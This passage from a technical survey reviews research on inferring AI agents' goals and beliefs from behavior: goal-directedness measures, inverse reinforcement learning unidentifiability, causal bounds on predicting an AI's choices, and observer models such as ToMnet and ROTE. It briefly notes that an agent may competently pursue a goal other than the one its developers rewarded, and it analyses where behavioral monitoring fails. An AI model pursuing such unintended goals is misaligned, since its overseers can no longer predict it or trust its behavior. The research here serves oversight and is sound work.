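MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, drop the device family and ask how much better a goal predicts behavior than guessing does. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness, needs a model of how an imperfect agent with a given goal would act. For each level of success the agent could have, they take the most random policy that achieves it, so that the model assumes nothing about the agent beyond its goal and its competence. ("Entropy" is a measure of randomness.)

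Their example is a mouse in the middle of a corridor, with cheese at the left or right end. It can smell which, and it walks toward the cheese 80 percent of the time. Getting the cheese is worth +1 and missing it −1. With a single decision, the most random policies have the form

π(action) ∝ exp(β × expected utility of the action),

where β measures competence. At β = 0 the mouse moves at random, and as β grows it approaches perfect choice. The best fit here is β = ln 2, which gives the cheese a probability of exactly 0.8. The average log probability of the mouse's choices under this model is −0.50, compared with −0.69 for guessing, so the mouse scores 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, which is one bit. So does a mouse that always runs away from it, because β can be negative. MacDermott and colleagues mention that a minus sign could mark such cases.

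When an agent makes many decisions, its later mistakes affect what its earlier choices are worth. The algorithm handles this by working backward from the last step:

Q_t(s, a) = expected value of U_t + (1/β) ln Σ_b exp(β Q_{t+1}(s′, b)),

where U_t is the utility received at step t, s′ is the next state and b runs over the actions available there. An ordinary planner would put the value of the best next action in place of the logarithm. The model policy chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp(βQ_t). The algorithm then compares the utility that the real agent and the model policy obtain on average, raises β if the real agent obtains more, lowers it if the agent obtains less, and repeats. There is only one peak to find, so this reaches the best β. If nobody knows the goal, the algorithm can adjust a neural network that represents the utility function at the same time, but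 that search may stop short of the best answer.

MacDermott and colleagues prove that the score doesn't change when the utilities are multiplied by a nonzero constant or have a constant added to them, and that it is zero for any outcome the system can't affect. They also prove that if an agent's choices influence a later outcome only through an earlier one, such as next week's result through tomorrow's, the agent scores at least as high for the earlier outcome. This makes goals easier to detect from short records, but a high score doesn't show whether an outcome is an end or a means.

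They tested the measure in CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid where the agent has to get from the top left corner to the top right without falling off a cliff along the top row. A wind sometimes pushes the agent toward the edge. The goal is worth +10, the cliff −10 and every other square −1. In one experiment, they enlarged the goal from one square to four and measured the best policy for each version.

| Goal squares | Score for the true reward | Average score for rewards found by search |
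|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

A larger goal is easier to reach, so reaching it is weaker evidence of trying. The search still found high scores because the policy always headed for the nearest goal squares, and a narrower goal containing only those squares predicted its path better than the true goal did. With a single goal square, the search's result scored lower than the true reward, so the search can miss a better answer.

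In another experiment, the policy took random actions at rates from 10 to 90 percent. As expected, the scores dropped toward zero as the rate rose. But even at 10 percent, the true reward scored only 2.4, while the search found another reward that scored 26.1. This is probably because the model assigns a low probability to mistakes that lose a lot of reward, whereas this policy acted randomly as often beside the cliff as anywhere else. The error model of Orseau and colleagues would have fit it much better. From the scores alone, an observer would have concluded that the agent with the 10 percent rate wanted something other than the true reward, even though it nearly always chose the best action for that reward.

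Compared with *Agents and Devices*, the measure gives a graded score instead of a choice between two families of models, and it works for any outcome in a causal model of the system and its surroundings. It can also search through very large classes of goals. But it drops the comparison with a policy description. "It goes toward the cheese four times in five" predicts the mouse exactly as well as the goal does, so the score of 0.19 measures only an advantage over guessing. The parking gate would also score high for letting cars in.

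The score also depends on which outcomes are considered. If they include the system's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, because some utility function rewards exactly those actions. For this reason, MacDermott and colleagues see little point in measuring how goal-directed a language model is toward the text it writes. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt et al., 2025) instead compares a model's performance on a task with what its measured abilities would allow. A model scores 1 if it makes full use of those abilities and 0 if it does no better than random. A model that is bad at measuring blocks can therefore score 1 without building the best tower, because the score separates a lack of ability from a lack of motivation.

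### Agency without a class of non-agents

McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, question whether anyone can distinguish agents from non-agents by their behavior at all. They study what it means to treat a system *as if* it were an agent, whether or not it is one. They start from the system's complete policy, so limited data is not an issue. They then look for imagined environments, each with an event that counts as success, in which no other policy would have a higher chance of succeeding at least once. Each such environment is a permissible account of what the system believes and wants, even if it doesn't resemble the system's actual environment.

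Every system has at least one account of this kind, though it may be trivial. Some accounts are complete, meaning that only one policy is best in the imagined environment, so anyone who knows the account can predict everything the system will do. McGregor and colleagues prove that the systems with a complete account are exactly the deterministic ones. A complete account of the parking gate could describe a world in which success becomes impossible as soon as the gate departs from its eight rules, which makes following them the only best policy. A system that randomizes can't have a complete account, because if a mixture of fixed policies is best, each of those policies is equally good.

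They call this "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'" and direct it at the approach of Orseau and colleagues. If being an agent means acting optimally for some goal and some beliefs, agents don't behave in any distinctive way that a test could detect. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025), the companion paper with the proofs, repeats the doubt about this approach. The theorem rules out a test that makes no assumptions about which goals and beliefs are plausible. But Orseau and colleagues offered a comparison relative to an observer's priors, and a prior that favors short goals would give the strange account of the parking gate very little weight. McGregor and colleagues name the lack of any such ranking as a limitation of their framework. They doubt that accounts like the one for the gate would ever be useful, and suspect that the answer lies in the limits on what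 real agents can compute and remember.

Such limits can change the theory's conclusions considerably. For example, suppose a driver must take the second exit but can't remember whether she has passed the first. She fails if she always exits or always drives on, but succeeds a quarter of the time if she flips a coin at each exit. The best policy for a driver without memory is therefore random.

The framework also implies that an observer can mispredict a system's action by reasoning from what it probably believes. Suppose a system needs to succeed only once and has a 90 percent chance of succeeding on its first step. After a success, only action A can bring a second one, while after a failure only action B can bring success. The system can't tell which has happened. It should always do B, because its choice matters only if the first step failed. An observer who reasoned that it probably believes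 the first step succeeded would predict A. McGregor and colleagues show that one can attribute beliefs that follow Bayes' rule to such a system, provided those beliefs include the assumption that it hasn't succeeded yet.

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) argues for a broader conclusion, that whether something is an agent always depends on choices the observer makes. The observer has to decide where the system ends and its surroundings begin, which variables could cause its actions, what counts as a meaningful goal and what counts as adapting. For example, a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees could be described as having that goal. Abel and colleagues make a philosophical argument without a formal proof, and describe the choices as arbitrary. The choices are less arbitrary for a forecaster, because some lead to lower log loss than others,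 and Abel and colleagues themselves suggest predictive power as a possible way to choose.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, reach a similar conclusion from the details of the mouse example. They ask whether the mouse wants this piece of cheese or any cheese, and whether it would still come if it could eat only tomorrow. They also add a second mouse. If the first mouse sees the second walk away from the cheese, it has to work out whether the second is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell, and the second may also be reasoning about the first. Models that capture this quickly become too large to compute. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goal-directedness measures only how well a formal model fits a system. That is a serious objection for anyone who wants to discover a system's true nature. For prediction, differences between versions of a goal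 matter only when they lead to different forecasts, which they often do in a new environment.

*Artificial Empathy* (Kuhn, Pang and Chauhan, 2026) replaced hand-written models of agents with an agent trained by reinforcement learning to collect food in a 15-by-15 grid. A second system started from this agent's network and watched a different agent, which had learned to go to the lower left edge, alongside a decoy that moved at random. It adjusted the network to predict what would happen next on the assumption that an agent was choosing the actions, with a penalty for moving far from the original weights. After 35 episodes, the adjusted network played the edge game far better than a random walk and nearly as well as the agent it had watched. This suggests that one agent's experience can help to pick out another agent without a list of devices. A decoy that followed walls would have been a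 harder test than one that moved at random, because its behavior would be regular without being directed at the edge.

### From one record to a new environment

The losses in the maze experiments measure prediction, since each one adds up the errors in forecasting each step from the steps before it. But all of these steps come from the same maze with the balloons in the same places. "It wants the magenta balloon" and "it wants to reach that corner" give every recorded step the same probability, and their predictions differ only once someone moves the balloon.

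The goal that fits best is sometimes the wrong one to use. In CliffWorld with four goal squares, the narrow goal predicted the policy's path better than the true reward did. But if the agent plans by the true reward and someone blocks the nearest squares, it will go to the remaining ones, which the narrow goal gives no reason to expect. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that their measure describes behavior only in the conditions where they measured it. Two policies that differ only in their first move can get very different scores, because that move takes them to different parts of the grid.

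Even knowing a system's goals may not be enough to predict its behavior, because its past behavior can fit more than one set of beliefs, as in the medical example from Bellot and colleagues.

An observer who can change the environment is much better placed to tell agents from devices. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton et al., 2023) defines agents as systems that would adapt their behavior if their actions affected the world differently. A rock may happen to be the right size to reduce the flow of water through a pipe, but it won't grow if the pipe gets wider. MacDermott and colleagues object that the formal version of this test depends on how the observer labels the variables, so it finds an agent in one description of the mouse but not in another that is essentially the same. They still consider testing how a system responds to changes in its environment a promising way to tell true goals from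 accidental ones.

In the staircase example, where the added rule had a quarter of the device weight, ten steps left the odds between agent and device about even. Suppose someone then moves the red balloon so that the best action is to turn back. The agent model gives turning back a probability of 11/12. The rule gives 11/12 to carrying on up the stairs and divides the remaining 1/12 among the other three actions, so turning back gets 1/36. If the system turns back, that step favors the agent model over the rule by 33 to 1, and if it carries on, the step favors the rule by the same ratio.

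## Proofs about what behavior can reveal

Moving one balloon can be enough to tell one particular goal from one particular rule. Several research groups have asked what an observer could learn in general, usually assuming unlimited records of the agent's behavior. If the observer is still uncertain under that assumption, watching for longer won't help.

### Why many reward functions fit the same behavior

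Suppose an agent moves along a row of three rooms, A, B and C. Wherever it starts, it walks right until it reaches C and then stays there. At each step it gets the reward of the room it enters or stays in, with a discount factor of 0.9. Both of these reward functions make its behavior optimal:

- A = 0, B = 0.5, C = 1
- A = 0.5, B = 0, C = 1

With the lower reward function, for example, staying in A forever is worth 0.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 5, while walking to C is worth 0 + 0.9 / (1 − 0.9) = 9. If someone locks the door to C while the agent is outside, the agent settles in B with the upper reward function and in A with the lower one.

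Ng and Russell worked out in 2000 exactly which reward functions fit a given policy. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write the condition as

(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every action a.

R lists the reward of each state, P_a holds the probabilities of moving from state to state under action a, P_π holds those probabilities under the observed policy, and I is the identity matrix. The product (I − γP_π)⁻¹R is the total discounted reward from each state onward if the agent follows its policy. The condition therefore requires that following the policy is at least as good as taking any other action once and then returning to the policy. Infinitely many reward functions usually meet this condition. R = 0 always does, because an agent that gets the same reward everywhere has no reason to prefer one behavior to another.

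Some of this ambiguity is harmless. Rewards of (1, 2, 3, 4) for four states lead to the same choices as (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1) in every environment, since subtracting 1 and dividing by 3 only changes the units. Amin and Singh call this representational unidentifiability. They call the ambiguity in the three rooms experimental, because the two reward functions lead to different behavior in some other environment.

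### What an observer gains by choosing the environments

Amin and Singh prove that an observer can remove the experimental ambiguity by choosing the right environments, if the observer is free to build any environment from the same states and actions and the agent always acts optimally. The number of environments needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of states and of the precision the observer wants.

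A simplified version shows why so few environments are enough. Suppose the observer already knows which room the agent likes best and which it likes least, and sets their rewards to 1 and 0. In every other room, the observer installs two buttons. One keeps the agent in that room forever. The other sends it permanently to the best room with probability 0.5, and otherwise to the worst. The agent will stay if the room's reward is above 0.5 and gamble if it is below. In the next environment, the observer changes the probability to 0.75 in rooms where the agent stayed and 0.25 in rooms where it gambled. Each environment halves the range of possible rewards for every room at once, so ten environments narrow each room's reward to a range of about 0.001, regardless of the number of rooms.

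Few observers can choose environments this freely. For those who must choose from a fixed list, Amin and Singh show that repeatedly picking the most informative environment is close to the best strategy. It also helps if the agent is somewhat random, because how often it chooses each option then shows how strongly it prefers that option. *Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves that if an agent's objective includes a bonus for randomness, its behavior under two different discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments, determines its reward function up to a constant.

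All of these results assume that the observer knows how the agent's choices depend on its rewards.

### Separating an agent's goals from its errors

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They use the word "planner" for whatever turns a reward function into a policy, including all of the agent's biases and mistakes. For any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy, because a planner can produce the same policy whatever the reward is. An observer sees only the policy, so behavior alone cannot rule out any reward function.

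A natural response is to prefer simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs both the planner and the reward function. They show that three useless explanations are always about as short as an explanation can be:

- The agent has no goal, and its planner simply outputs the policy.
- The agent greedily maximizes a reward of 1 for doing what the policy does and 0 for anything else.
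- The agent greedily minimizes the negative of that reward.

Any explanation that fits has to contain enough information to reproduce the policy, so it can't be much shorter than a description of the policy. Each of these three explanations is only a few lines longer than that description.

If an agent's behavior fits the reward function R and a certain planner, it also fits −R and a planner that reverses the sign of any reward before planning in the same way. Since reversing a sign takes very little code, a preference for simplicity can't distinguish an agent's goal from its opposite. Armstrong and Mindermann find that penalizing computing time, as a speed prior does, doesn't solve the problem either.

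They illustrate this with a game of poker. Alice has a full house, which Bob can beat only if he holds one particular pair of tens, but he has been betting confidently. She calls. Perhaps she wants to win money and has worked out that Bob probably doesn't have the tens. Or perhaps she is attracted to Bob, wants to flatter him by letting him win, and has concluded from his confidence that he does have the tens. In this hand, the two goals are exact negatives of each other. An observer who could follow Alice's reasoning could tell which goal she has, but would first need to know what each step referred to.

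The theorem applies only to "reasonable" programming languages, because someone could design a language in which the correct explanation has the shortest program. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that any explanation people would find sensible is much longer than the useless ones, since it must specify the strength of every bias. Their evidence includes disagreements between cultures about what is rational.

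A more important limit for forecasting is that the observer in the theorem already knows the complete policy and so can predict everything the agent will do. The rival explanations disagree only about what would happen if the planner changed. Suppose the refund agent pays most small claims and refuses most large ones. It may want to satisfy customers but misjudge large receipts, or it may want to save money but be careless with small claims. If the company then upgrades the model so that it makes fewer mistakes, an agent that wants satisfied customers will pay more of the large claims, while one that wants to save money will refuse more of the small ones.

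Armstrong and Mindermann themselves give the strongest reply to the theorem, which is that substantive assumptions about rationality can favor one explanation over others that fit the behavior equally well. People constantly judge each other's goals and mistakes and often agree, so they must share some assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational. Armstrong and Mindermann call these "normative assumptions" and argue that nobody can derive them from observation alone.

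Even two such assumptions rule out many explanations of an agent's behavior. The first is that the agent chooses better options more often than worse ones, whatever its goal. This excludes planners that ignore or minimize the reward, as well as the mirror image of every sensible explanation. The second is that rewards depend on results and not on the actions themselves, which excludes the reward that copies the policy. The Bayesian calculation in the maze relied on a stronger assumption of this kind when it allowed only four goals, one for each balloon.

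An observer of an AI agent can also use what is known about its training. Reinforcement learning favors actions that earn reward, so a well-trained agent is unlikely to be systematically bad at everything it attempts. But this is evidence only of competence, and an agent can competently pursue a goal other than the one its developers rewarded.

### When the assumptions about choice are wrong

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, calculated how wrong an observer's assumptions can be before they lead to the wrong reward function, even with unlimited data. They examined three common models of how agents choose:

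- In the optimality model, the agent always takes a best action.
- In the Boltzmann model, it takes action a in state s with a probability proportional to exp(βQ*(s, a)), where β measures competence, as for the mouse with the cheese, and Q* is the total reward it can expect if it takes that action and then acts optimally.
- In the maximum causal entropy model, it maximizes its reward plus a bonus for acting randomly.

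Skalse and Abate consider two standards for judging an inferred reward function. The weaker standard requires it to have the same optimal policies as the true reward function. The stricter one requires it to rank all policies in the same order as the true function does.

| Model the observer assumes | Errors it tolerates under the weaker standard | Errors it tolerates under the stricter standard |
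|---|---|---|
| Optimality | None | Fails even if the model is right |
| Boltzmann | Any, if the agent takes every action sometimes and the best ones most often | Only a wrong β |
| Maximum causal entropy | Some, but with no simple description | Only a wrong weight on randomness |

Under the weaker standard, the Boltzmann model therefore still works when the agent makes more mistakes in hard situations than in easy ones, as long as the best action remains the most common. It fails when the mistakes are systematic. If someone wants to file their tax return but puts it off nine days out of ten, an observer using this model will conclude that they don't want to file it.

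None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount factor. For example, suppose an agent can have a prize worth 5 to it now or one worth 8 in two steps. With a discount factor of 0.7, the later prize is worth 0.49 × 8 = 3.92 now, so the agent takes the nearer one. An observer who wrongly assumes that the agent doesn't discount will conclude that it values the nearer prize more, and will wrongly predict that it would choose the same prize when both are equally close.

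The models are also not robust to mistakes about the environment's dynamics, meaning the probabilities with which actions lead to results. Even if all of the observer's assumptions are right, the inferred reward function may give wrong predictions once the dynamics change. Behavior only reveals how good an action is on average over the results it can have in the old environment. If no door has ever led directly from room A to room C, any reward for using one is compatible with the records, and the observer can't tell whether the agent will use a new door there. Changing the agent's starting point doesn't cause this problem.

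These are strict standards. Skalse and Abate expect that if the observer's discount factor and dynamics are nearly right, the inferred optimal policies will be similar to the true ones, but they didn't analyze that case. Knowing something about the reward function can also help. For instance, if the agent gets a reward for only one kind of transition, an error about the discount factor no longer matters.

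For a language model that only writes text, the dynamics are known. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, describe writing as a decision process in which each action adds a piece of text to the existing text, so only the reward is unknown. Once the model uses tools or deals with customers, an observer may again misjudge the results of its actions.

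### World models and the limits of prediction

Bellot and colleagues begin with an agent whose goal the observer knows, and ask how much its behavior reveals about its beliefs. They assume that the agent acts on a world model, which they represent as a structural causal model. This is a set of variables, each with a rule that computes it from other variables and from unobserved random factors. An intervention replaces the rule for one variable with a fixed value and leaves the other rules unchanged. A belief is any statement about probabilities that follows from the world model. The agent chooses the decision with the highest expected utility according to its model, where the utility Y lies between 0 and 1. They claim only that such a model can describe the agent's behavior, not that the agent literally contains one.

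They also assume that the agent is grounded, which means that its beliefs about the effects of its decisions are correct in the environment where it was observed:

P̂_d(V) = P_d(V) for every decision d.

V stands for all the observed variables, P_d for their true probabilities when the agent makes decision d, and P̂_d for the agent's beliefs about them. P̂_d plausibly matches P_d for an agent that learned by trial and error in that environment. The observer has enough records to know P_d exactly.

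Someone then intervenes and sets a variable to z. The preference gap between two decisions is the expected utility of one minus that of the other, according to the agent's model of the changed environment. The agent is weakly predictable if the observer can rule out at least one decision because no world model that fits the records would make that decision the best choice. It is strongly predictable if the observer can rule out all decisions but one.

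Theorem 1 states that a grounded agent is weakly predictable in a context c if and only if there are two decisions d and d* for which

m_d p_d / (p_d + q_d) > (m_d\* p_d\* + q_d\*) / (p_d\* + q_d\*).

The context c is what the agent knows about the case. In the records for decision d, p_d is the probability that c and z occur together, m_d is the average utility when they do, and q_d is the probability that the variable has a value other than z. Given the records, the left side is the lowest utility the agent could expect from d after the intervention, and the right side is the highest it could expect from d\*. The observer can therefore rule out d\* if the worst case for d is better than the best case for d\*. If this holds for every alternative to d, the agent is strongly predictable.

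If the agent knows nothing specific about the case and the outcome is simply good (Y = 1) or bad (Y = 0), the condition reduces to

P_d(z, Y = 1) + P_d\*(z, Y = 0) > 1.

### The medical example

In the medical example from Bellot and colleagues, the AI chooses between treatment 0 and treatment 1, and blood pressure has two levels, 0 and 1. Patients come in five equally common types, but nobody can see which type a patient is. For the new patients, a second drug fixes blood pressure at level 1. The table gives the outcomes under two possible world models, with "yes" for a good outcome. Each pair shows the outcome of treatment 0 first, then treatment 1.

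| Patient type | Natural blood pressure | Without second drug, both models | With second drug, model 1 | With second drug, model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Level 1 | no, yes | no, yes | no, yes |
| 2 | Level 0 | no, yes | no, no | yes, no |
| 3 | Level 0 | yes, no | no, yes | yes, no |
| 4 | Level 1 | yes, yes | yes, yes | yes, yes |
| 5 | Level 0 | no, no | no, yes | yes, no |
| Good outcomes | | 40%, 60% | 20%, 80% | 80%, 40% |

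Without the second drug, the two models agree on everything, so both fit the records perfectly. With the second drug, an AI that acts on model 1 will choose treatment 1, and one that acts on model 2 will choose treatment 0. Types 1 and 4 have the same outcomes as before, because their blood pressure was already at level 1. The records don't show how the other three types would do at that level, so the models can differ on those outcomes.

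The bounds on the preference gaps follow from the same reasoning. At level 1, treatment 1 must work for at least 40 percent of patients (types 1 and 4). Treatment 0 works for type 4 and could work for all three unknown types, so it works for at most 80 percent. The AI's preference gap in favor of treatment 1 is therefore at least 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4. Treatment 0 must work for at least 20 percent, and treatment 1 could work for everyone, so the gap in favor of treatment 0 is at least 0.2 − 1 = −0.8. The observer could rule out a treatment only if the bound in favor of the other were above zero. Both bounds are negative, so the AI isn't even weakly predictable.

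No pattern of outcomes could have met the short condition here, because only 40 percent of patients were naturally at level 1. Each of the two probabilities is therefore at most 0.4, so their sum is at most 0.8, and the condition requires more than 1. Suppose instead that 80 percent had been at level 1, and that treatment 1 had worked for all of them but treatment 0 for only a quarter. The sum would then be 0.8 + 0.6 = 1.4, and the AI would be certain to choose treatment 1.

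Bellot and colleagues also prove that the bounds are at least as tight when the records come from several environments in which people have already intervened on some of the relevant variables. If the AI knows only that something about blood pressure has changed, but not what, the records rule out nothing, and the gap can lie anywhere between −1 and 1. In an intermediate case, the new patients are older and 90 percent of them are at level 1. If the AI knows that figure but not the reason for it, the lower bounds are −0.55 for treatment 1 and −1 for treatment 0.

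### Relaxing the assumptions

Real agents may have slightly wrong beliefs, or goals that differ from the ones their developers measure. Bellot and colleagues recalculated the bounds for the second-drug example under weaker assumptions.

| Assumption about the AI | Lower bound in favor of treatment 1 | Lower bound in favor of treatment 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Its beliefs match the records exactly | −0.40 | −0.80 |
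| Its beliefs may be off by up to 0.1 | −0.55 | −0.88 |
| It pursues a related goal that agrees with at least 90% of good outcomes | −0.64 | −0.82 |
| It pursues an unknown goal | −1 | −1 |

In the second row, error is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the AI and the records give to any event. In the third row, the AI has its own idea of health, which covers at least 90 percent of the patients the official measure counts as healthy. The observer can then say something about the AI's preferences without knowing exactly what it wants.

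An agent may also fail to distinguish between options that are almost equally good. The observer can then rule something out only if the worst case for one decision beats the best case for another by some margin λ.

Knowing what the AI believes about causes can narrow the range instead. Suppose the AI believes that no hidden factor affects both blood pressure and recovery. It will then expect patients whom the drug moves to level 1 to do as well as those who were already there. Among patients already at level 1, treatment 0 worked for half and treatment 1 for all, so the AI would choose treatment 1. Bellot and colleagues use a weaker version of this assumption, which has to hold only among patients who are alike in some other observed respect. This version also tightens the bounds. Even if the assumption is true, it helps the observer only if it is part of the AI's world model.

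The framework also leaves out feedback loops and doesn't use anything the AI says about its own plans. An AI trained never to take certain harmful actions, whatever their expected utility, would need a different analysis.

### Beliefs about harm and fairness

The same method shows how much an observer can learn about whether an AI believes its decisions are harmful or unfair. Bellot and colleagues count a treatment as harmful to a patient who would have done better with the alternative. Records of average outcomes limit how common the AI can believe such harm to be. In the medical example without the second drug, treatment 0 works for 40 percent of patients and treatment 1 fails for 40 percent, so treatment 1 must harm between 0 and 40 percent of patients compared with treatment 0. In the table, the share is 20 percent, because only type 3 does well with treatment 0 and badly with treatment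 1.

Fairness is harder to infer. Under the definition used in these proofs, a decision is fair to someone if the AI believes that it would have had the same expected utility had that person belonged to another group, such as another gender. The records show how people in each group actually fared, but not how the same people would have fared in the other group. If a decision works out well for 70 percent of a group, the AI could believe that belonging to the other group would have changed that proportion by anything from −0.7 to 0.3. This range always includes zero, so an observer can never conclude from behavior that the AI considers its decisions unfair. The range also always has a width of 1, so the observer can't conclude that the AI considers them even approximately fair.

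This result depends on the definition of fairness. If it means only that a person's group has no direct effect on the outcome when everything else is held fixed, the records do give useful bounds on the AI's beliefs.

### What the proofs mean for each description

An intentional forecast about an intervention is often a range. In the medical example, the AI's preference for treatment 1 over treatment 0 can be anything from −0.4 to 0.8. The theorem doesn't assign probabilities within that range. A forecaster who treats every value as equally likely will put the probability that the AI prefers treatment 1 at 0.8 / 1.2, or about 0.67, but the records don't support that assumption over any other. To do better, the forecaster needs evidence about the AI's world model, or records from an environment in which someone has already fixed patients' blood pressure.

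A policy summary has the same gap in its records and no assumptions about beliefs or goals to narrow the possibilities. If the AI has nearly always chosen treatment 1, which works more often without the second drug, the summary suggests that it will keep doing so. That prediction is right if the AI acts on model 1 but not if it acts on model 2. But the proof applies to an AI that knows about the second drug and takes it into account. If nobody tells the AI about the drug and the patient's file looks the same as before, the AI's input hasn't changed, and the policy summary predicts its choice without a world model.

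A persona description narrows the possibilities by drawing on what people have written about similar characters. If the medical AI is playing a cautious doctor, a forecaster may expect it to look up how the two drugs interact, or to keep to the established treatment until someone has tested the combination. Like Armstrong and Mindermann's normative assumptions, these expectations specify which goals and mistakes are likely to go together. The proofs neither justify such expectations nor rule them out. They show that a forecaster can't derive them from behavior in the old environment, and so needs separate evidence that the model resembles a cautious doctor when it faces an unfamiliar combination of drugs.

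## Experiments on reinforcement learning agents

Bellot and colleagues proved that even perfect records are sometimes not enough to predict an agent's next choice. The proof doesn't show how often this happens with agents that people train. Researchers have tested this by having different observers predict the same agents' behavior, moving trained agents into changed environments, and looking for plans inside an agent's network.

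### Inverse planning

In inverse planning, an observer infers an agent's goal from how likely its moves would be under each possible goal, as Orseau and colleagues did with the four balloons. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, tested whether people infer goals this way. Sixteen participants watched a dot move through a maze with three lettered goals and a wall that sometimes had a gap. The animation paused before the dot reached a goal, and the participants rated how likely each goal was. In a second experiment, another 16 people saw the whole path and judged which goal the dot was pursuing at an earlier point.

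The researchers compared these ratings with four models. Three assumed that the dot tends to take short paths to its goal, with some random error. The fourth was a simple heuristic that used only the dot's latest move. The table shows how strongly each model's output correlated with people's ratings.

| Model | Goal at the pause | Earlier goal, in hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 |
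| One goal, with a possible stop on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 |
| A goal that can change | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Latest move only | 0.96 | 0.91 |

The heuristic did almost as well as the best model because a dot's latest move usually points toward its goal. It fell behind when the latest moves fit two goals equally well. For example, when the dot went around a wall with a gap in it, people rated the upper goal nearly twice as likely as the lower one, because a dot heading for the lower goal would have gone through the gap. The heuristic's ratings for the two goals were about equal.

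These correlations measure agreement with people's judgments. The researchers designed the paths and marked the possible goals in the maze, so the results don't show how well inverse planning predicts an agent whose goals nobody has listed.

To predict an agent's next action, the observer averages the predictions for each possible goal, weighted by how probable that goal is. Suppose the dot reaches a fork, and the observer thinks its goal is A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3. If the dot would go left with probability 0.9 for A and 0.2 for B, the predicted probability of left is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69. The same calculation works after someone moves a wall, because the planner can work out new routes. *Bayesian models of human action understanding* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2005) had already described using the method to predict actions in new situations and under changed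 constraints.

### ToMnet, an observer that learns from other agents

Inverse planning requires someone to write down the possible goals and a model of how agents plan. Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018), in *Machine Theory of Mind*, instead trained a neural network called ToMnet to predict agents from their behavior alone. ("Theory of mind" is the psychologists' term for the ability to attribute beliefs and desires to others.)

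ToMnet has three parts. The first takes records of an agent's past episodes and condenses them into a list of numbers that describes the agent's character. The second takes the current episode so far and produces a similar list for the agent's current mental state. The third combines both lists with the current situation to predict the agent's next action, which object it will take and which squares it will visit. The researchers trained all three parts together on many agents, so that ToMnet could begin predicting a new agent's behavior after only a few episodes.

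The agents moved around an 11-by-11 grid with four objects. Some were planners with a favorite object, and for a fifth of these, the penalty for moving was so high that they generally took whatever was closest. ToMnet could distinguish these agents from the other planners after a single episode. If an agent had made a long trip to the orange object, ToMnet predicted that it would go to the orange object from anywhere in a new maze. If the agent had taken a nearby green object, ToMnet predicted that it would again take something nearby.

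Rabinowitz and colleagues then trained ToMnet on 120 reinforcement learning agents and tested its predictions on 120 new ones. Some of these agents were blind, some could see their immediate surroundings but had no memory, and some had both sight and memory. ToMnet inferred each agent's type from its past episodes. It predicted, for instance, that blind agents would keep going until they hit a wall and then turn. It also sorted the agents without memory into two groups that the researchers hadn't known about, one that explored by keeping a wall on its left and one that kept a wall on its right. Orseau and colleagues would count this wall-following as the behavior of a device, and ToMnet predicted it with the same network that it used for goal-seekers.

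Another experiment tested whether ToMnet could predict actions based on false beliefs. An agent saw its favorite object, then walked away to complete another task. Before it returned, the objects sometimes swapped places. Agents that could see the swap became much less likely to turn back toward the old location, while agents that couldn't see it behaved as before. ToMnet's input included every swap, yet it correctly predicted that distant swaps would affect the agents less. But its predictions didn't change sharply at the edge of an agent's view, and it overestimated the effect of swaps the agent couldn't see. It learned this pattern even when its training data contained no swaps.

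ToMnet's description of an agent is a list of numbers with no explicit goals or beliefs, which makes it a kind of policy description. But when the researchers limited how much information the list could carry, some of the numbers came to represent the agent's favorite object, so a compact summary of these agents' behavior had to include something like a goal.

The 120 new agents had the same designs and tasks as the agents ToMnet was trained on and differed only in the random initial weights of their networks. In a simpler experiment with agents that moved at random, ToMnet predicted new agents better when they came from the population it had trained on. An observer like ToMnet can therefore be out of distribution even when the agent is in a familiar environment.

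### Predicting agents with short programs

Jha, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Others' Minds as Code*, describe agents with computer programs. Their system, ROTE, shows a language model a record of what an agent saw and did, and asks it for many short Python programs that could have produced that record. ROTE then weights the programs by Bayes' rule, allowing for errors as Orseau and colleagues did for their agents. Its forecast is a weighted average over the best programs.

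A program of this kind is a policy description, since it maps observations and a small memory to actions. Unlike a table of past moves, it also covers cases the observer has never seen. For example, "go up until you hit a wall, then go down" applies in any grid. The program gives a definite rule for which new cases count as similar to the old ones, which a policy description usually lacks. But like the devices in Solomonoff's mixture, a program can also contain a planner and a target, such as "find the shortest path to a green block", and it is then an intentional description written in code.

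Jha and colleagues compared ROTE with three other methods:

- Behavior cloning trains a neural network to imitate recorded actions. For the grid world, they used a network similar to ToMnet.
- AutoToM uses a language model to propose an agent's goals and beliefs, and then applies inverse planning.
- Direct prompting asks a language model for the next action.

The main test used a grid world with walls and colored blocks, where each agent followed one of ten scripts. Some scripts were simple patrols, while three used a search algorithm to plan routes, for example to carry a green block to a corner. In another version, people controlled the agents. The table gives each method's share of correct predictions several steps ahead, using whichever of three small language models worked best for that method.

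| Method | Scripted agents | Human players |
|---|---|---|
| ROTE | 52% | 33% |
| Direct prompting | 34% | 18% |
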